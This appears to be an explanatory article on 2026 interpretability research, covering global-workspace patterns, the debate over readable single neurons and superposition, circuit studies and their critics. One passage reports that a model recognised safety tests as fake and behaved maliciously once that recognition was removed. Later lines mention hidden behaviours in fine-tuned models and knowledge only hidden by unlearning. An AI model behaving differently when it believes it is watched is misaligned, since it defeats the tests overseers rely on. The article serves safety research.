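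Gurnee and colleagues compare these patterns to the "global workspace", which some neuroscientists believe holds the small part of the brain's activity that a person can report and reason with. People can describe a plan to go shopping, for example, but not the activity that adjusts their posture, as Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains. When the researchers suppressed these patterns in a model, it still wrote fluently and made sense of its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Most of the model's features lay outside the workspace. A similar division in Haiku might explain why it couldn't report how it adds, though that is speculation.

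The researchers don't claim that models have experiences. They also note that a transformer has no obvious counterpart to the brain's separate processors for different senses, or to the loops through which the workspace sends information back. The neuroscientists who helped develop the theory questioned the researchers while they were still writing the paper. It changed partly in response, according to Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

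The lens gave a new reason not to rely on behavioural tests alone. During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the workspace, which suggests that the model had recognised it was being tested. When the researchers removed these patterns, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways the ordinary test had not revealed.

They also predicted that, if a model reasons with things it might say, training it to say something different when interrupted should change what it does when nobody interrupts. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone stopped it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without the interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the workspace, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

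This comes closer to Sharkey and colleagues' standard than a diagram does, because the researchers used what they knew about a mechanism to choose a new kind of training and predict its effect. The improvement disappeared when they removed those particular patterns. That result is hard to explain by saying only that anyone would expect a model to behave better after training on ethical statements, though this may explain the improvement itself.

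## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons can be read

Anthropic's researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku through an imperfect copy because they thought nobody could make sense of the model's own neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in a 26,000-word essay that researchers can read the neurons themselves, which would make a copy unnecessary. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the essay started a widespread debate over whether large language models are easier to understand, and therefore to control, than people had thought.

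### The neuron for cats and cars

Cammarata had helped create the view he was attacking. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described the inside of InceptionV1, an early version of the Inception network from the random-label experiment. Many of its neurons detected something recognizable, and the connections between them made sense too. Neurons for curves fed a neuron for circles, and neurons for wheels and windows fed one for cars.

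But one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron with several apparently unrelated meanings polysemantic. Such neurons make circuits hard to follow, because a strong connection from the cat-and-car neuron could carry information about either animals or vehicles. *Zoom In* called them "a major challenge" and expressed hope that people might one day "unfold" a network into neurons with one meaning each. In InceptionV1's last layer, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

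### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed the idea to explain why some neurons match a single feature and others don't. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* points out that if every neuron stood for one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts.

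Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature its own pair of activities: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. On a graph these are three arrows of length 1, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°. When several features are present, their pairs add up. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in that feature's pair, adds the two products and replaces a negative total with zero. With only A present, the reading for A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which becomes 0.

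| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single feature comes through perfectly, two at once come through at half strength, and all three cancel out. Researchers call this interference, and it causes few errors when features are rare. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 0.03% of inputs. A layer that gave A and B a neuron each and ignored C would make errors on 1% of inputs. Features can also interfere less in larger layers. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 neurons typically interfere by only about 0.03, so such a layer can hold far more than 1,000 rare features.

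Neuron 1's activity is −0.5 for both B and C, so it can't be used alone to tell them apart. Rotating all three arrows by 90° would store the features equally well, but neuron 1's activity would then be 0 for A and have opposite signs for B and C. If networks store features this way, the mixture in any one neuron is an accident of training, and studying it is a waste of time. Many researchers accepted this view. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues wrote in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) that recent evidence pointed to superposition.

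Some earlier results conflicted with the view that single neurons usually can't be read. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) sampled 50 neurons from a late layer of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, and judged 76% of them interpretable.

### Cammarata's new reading

Cammarata now says he and his colleagues misread the cat-and-car neuron. According to *Media Monitor*, he thinks it detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

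Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean the network stored the car feature across those neurons for later neurons to read back out, as in the last three columns of the table. But no later neuron reads that combination. Cammarata says this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

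Cammarata's best evidence is an experiment on InceptionV1's last layer. He retrained the network using newer ways of arranging layers that help the deep ones learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that last layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If unrelated features share neurons because the network is short of room, the smallest versions should have had the strangest mixtures of features. Cammarata reports that they instead had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger version had separate neurons for particular cars.

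This is strong evidence against superposition as an explanation for the mixed neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, since the mixtures disappeared while the number of neurons stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about networks in general. Whether a neuron is "easy to interpret" is also a judgement, and people can find a common theme in almost any set of pictures. A V shape explains the cat-and-car neuron well only if the neuron also responds to other V-shaped things.

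Cammarata thinks most of the neurons that still look polysemantic have grown offshoots during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These meanings might well seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but someone who had followed it through training could explain them, so the mixture isn't arbitrary.

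### The estimate for language models

In most current language models, a neuron's activity can be strongly negative or strongly positive. The neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. If the function gives 2 and the other sum is −3, the neuron's activity is −6. The network multiplies this activity by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total that all later layers can use.

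Cammarata therefore counts a neuron's positive and negative sides separately and calls each side a pole. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. They found something similar in much larger models, including Kimi K3. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and tests, so the gap doesn't measure progress precisely.

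The 90% also depends on what counts as "one job". When one neuron is strongly active, the text is about the Titanic, but when it is weakly active, the text may be about other voyages or steam engines. Cammarata admits that the share changes with how much of this weak activity is included, and he says readers should treat the number as a rough guide.

### Testing neurons by what they do

Before the essay appeared, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had compared neurons with the features that researchers extract by fitting a sparse autoencoder. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, and the grammar of phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", which "have" should follow rather than "has". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice, kept the most important ones and replaced the activity of all the others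 with its average. Then they calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with no neurons kept) / (full model's score − score with no neurons kept)

The score is the model's preference for the right form of the verb. If the score is 5 for the full model, 4.5 for the circuit and 0 for a model with no neurons kept, the faithfulness is 0.9. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing just those neurons eliminated nearly all of the preference.

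Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because researchers had measured the output of a whole layer, which mixes the contributions of thousands of neurons. When Arora and colleagues measured each neuron's own activity instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the rest of the gap with sparse autoencoders. They also repeated the Dallas experiment from the Claude study and found small sets of neurons that carried out steps such as getting from a city to its state. They could change the model's answer by changing those neurons. Their graphs used the model's own neurons instead of a fitted copy, so they had no points representing what a copy had missed.

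A circuit of only 200 neurons could still be unreadable, because every one of them could be a mixture. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested readability more directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They used Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like Kimi K3, selects a few experts for each token.

They first removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on every token, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. At a loss of 2, that means the model typically gives the right token about 6% less probability. They then traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorted its uses into groups they call modes. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

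AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model, which saw only the description, had to pass three tests:

- It had to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and it was right 95% of the time.
- It had to predict the neuron's activity token by token. When these predictions replaced the real activity, they repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
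- It had to write new text for the neuron, and this text activated it more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test uses random text, which is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" is enough to rule out a recipe or a football report, but passages about Utah would show whether the neuron is specific to Colorado. The second test is harder to pass with a vague description, though the 73% figure applies only when the neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues reply that neurons have most of their influence when they are strongly active. They also say that some neurons are polysemantic.

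Later in November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, suggested why neurons had seemed so confusing. Most researchers had looked at what makes a neuron active, while Shone and Dunlap looked at what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B is active for text about password cracking and about the Gospels. In both cases it makes "John" more likely, for the password tool John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention John.

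A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also answered an older objection, that models spread each fact over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The "John" neuron also shows how much the choice of criterion matters, since it is a clear example of a polysemantic neuron when judged by its inputs but has one simple job when judged by its output. The output doesn't show which John the text is about, so anyone who wants to follow the model's reasoning still needs to know the inputs.

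### How many neurons a person would have to read

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal experiment on 23 models whose parameters are public. The group asked how many neurons each model has to keep on each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

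| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A person spending one second on each neuron would need more than three days to go through the 286,000 neurons behind a single token, even with better descriptions of individual neurons.

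The group also points out that Goodfire's model has a shared expert that processes every token, and that Tigges and colleagues left it intact. With those neurons counted, the experiment kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit. That is still a small share, so the correction affects the figure more than it weakens the conclusion.

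### Early objections

MIT Technology Review's article appeared on 19 October, three weeks before the technical study. In it, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. His first complaint is weaker now that Tigges and colleagues and Anthropic's researchers have published measurements. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had worked out how a small network does clock-face addition, found the work interesting but said it didn't change the big picture of interpretability much.

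According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that people can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts the neurons whose job someone can state, while Hilton's figure is about the model's workings, which include how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

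The new results, like all such research, also need controls against false findings. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some experiments that intervene in a network can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are random. They want researchers to test every explanation against serious alternatives. Tigges and colleagues included a control of this kind, with random directions in place of neurons.

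The choice of text can also mislead. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of sentences. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) therefore asks how accurate neuron descriptions remain on nonsense, on patterns the model has to learn from its prompt, and on prompts designed to get around its safety training. testingthewaters also proposes that an explanation should be more informative about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt. A description that works only on ordinary text would be of limited use, because people worry most about unusual inputs.

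### Knowing the parts without knowing how they combine

The small network for exclusive-or has two neurons. One counts how many of the two inputs are 1, and the other is active only when both are. These descriptions are exactly right, but they don't settle what the network computes, because that also depends on how the output combines the two neurons:

| Weight on the first neuron | Weight on the second neuron | The output is positive when |
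|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | exactly one input is 1 |
| 1 | −1 | at least one input is 1 |
| 0 | 1 | both inputs are 1 |

Only two numbers are missing here, but two layers of 1,000 neurons can have a million connections between them, and someone who had labelled all 2,000 neurons would still have to work out which connections matter. An essay on InceptionV1's *curve detectors* had already said there would be a path to complete understanding if every neuron was meaningful "and their connections formed meaningful circuits".

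The connections in a language model can be misleading even when its parts are clear. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that features in different layers interact through the running total, which has too few dimensions to keep them all apart. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 14,336 neurons, but the running total has only 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another, so some neurons' outputs must interfere even if every neuron has one clear job.

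The effect on the weights is the same as in the example with two neurons, where multiplying A's pair by B's gives −0.5. This looks like a connection between the two features, although it serves no purpose in the network. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers had found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Cammarata may therefore be right that neurons are mostly readable, while superposition still makes it hard to read how they work together.

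*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions a related assumption, that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model. The same objection applies to a list of neurons. The microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied is an extreme example. Its transistors are very simple and well understood, but listing them doesn't explain how the chip runs Donkey Kong.

### Whether a short description exists

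Even a complete account of the connections might be useless to people. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, note that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The weights are at least a billion times larger. They argue that if such a short explanation could capture what the model does, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that does the same thing. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in a picture, people would have solved the problem long ago.

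The argument works well against the hope of explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but people understand many things that wouldn't fit in one. A reader can use a library catalogue to find the right book, even though the catalogue doesn't replace the books. Similarly, an engineer who wants to know why a model gave one bad answer needs the few parts that produced it and a reliable way to find them, so the explanation can be short even if a description of the whole model can't be.

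Hendrycks and Hiscott have a stronger point about exceptions. Much of a model's size may be used to handle rare cases that no simple rule covers, and a summary leaves those out first. Many of the dangers also lie in rare cases. This is a reason for caution about the 2.9% rise in loss. In the earlier example, learning to add could lower the average loss by as little as 0.000023, because so few tokens are answers to sums. At a loss of 2, a 2.9% rise is about 2,500 times as large, so the weak activities that Tigges and colleagues removed could include many rare abilities.

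Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. They say research on neurons and circuits has produced almost nothing of practical value. Some of the 2026 results suggest otherwise. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than keyword search, though usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and helped show that most of the methods the researchers tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem only to hide it.

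None of these uses requires a complete description of a model. Such a description used to be the main long-term goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without putting it into words.
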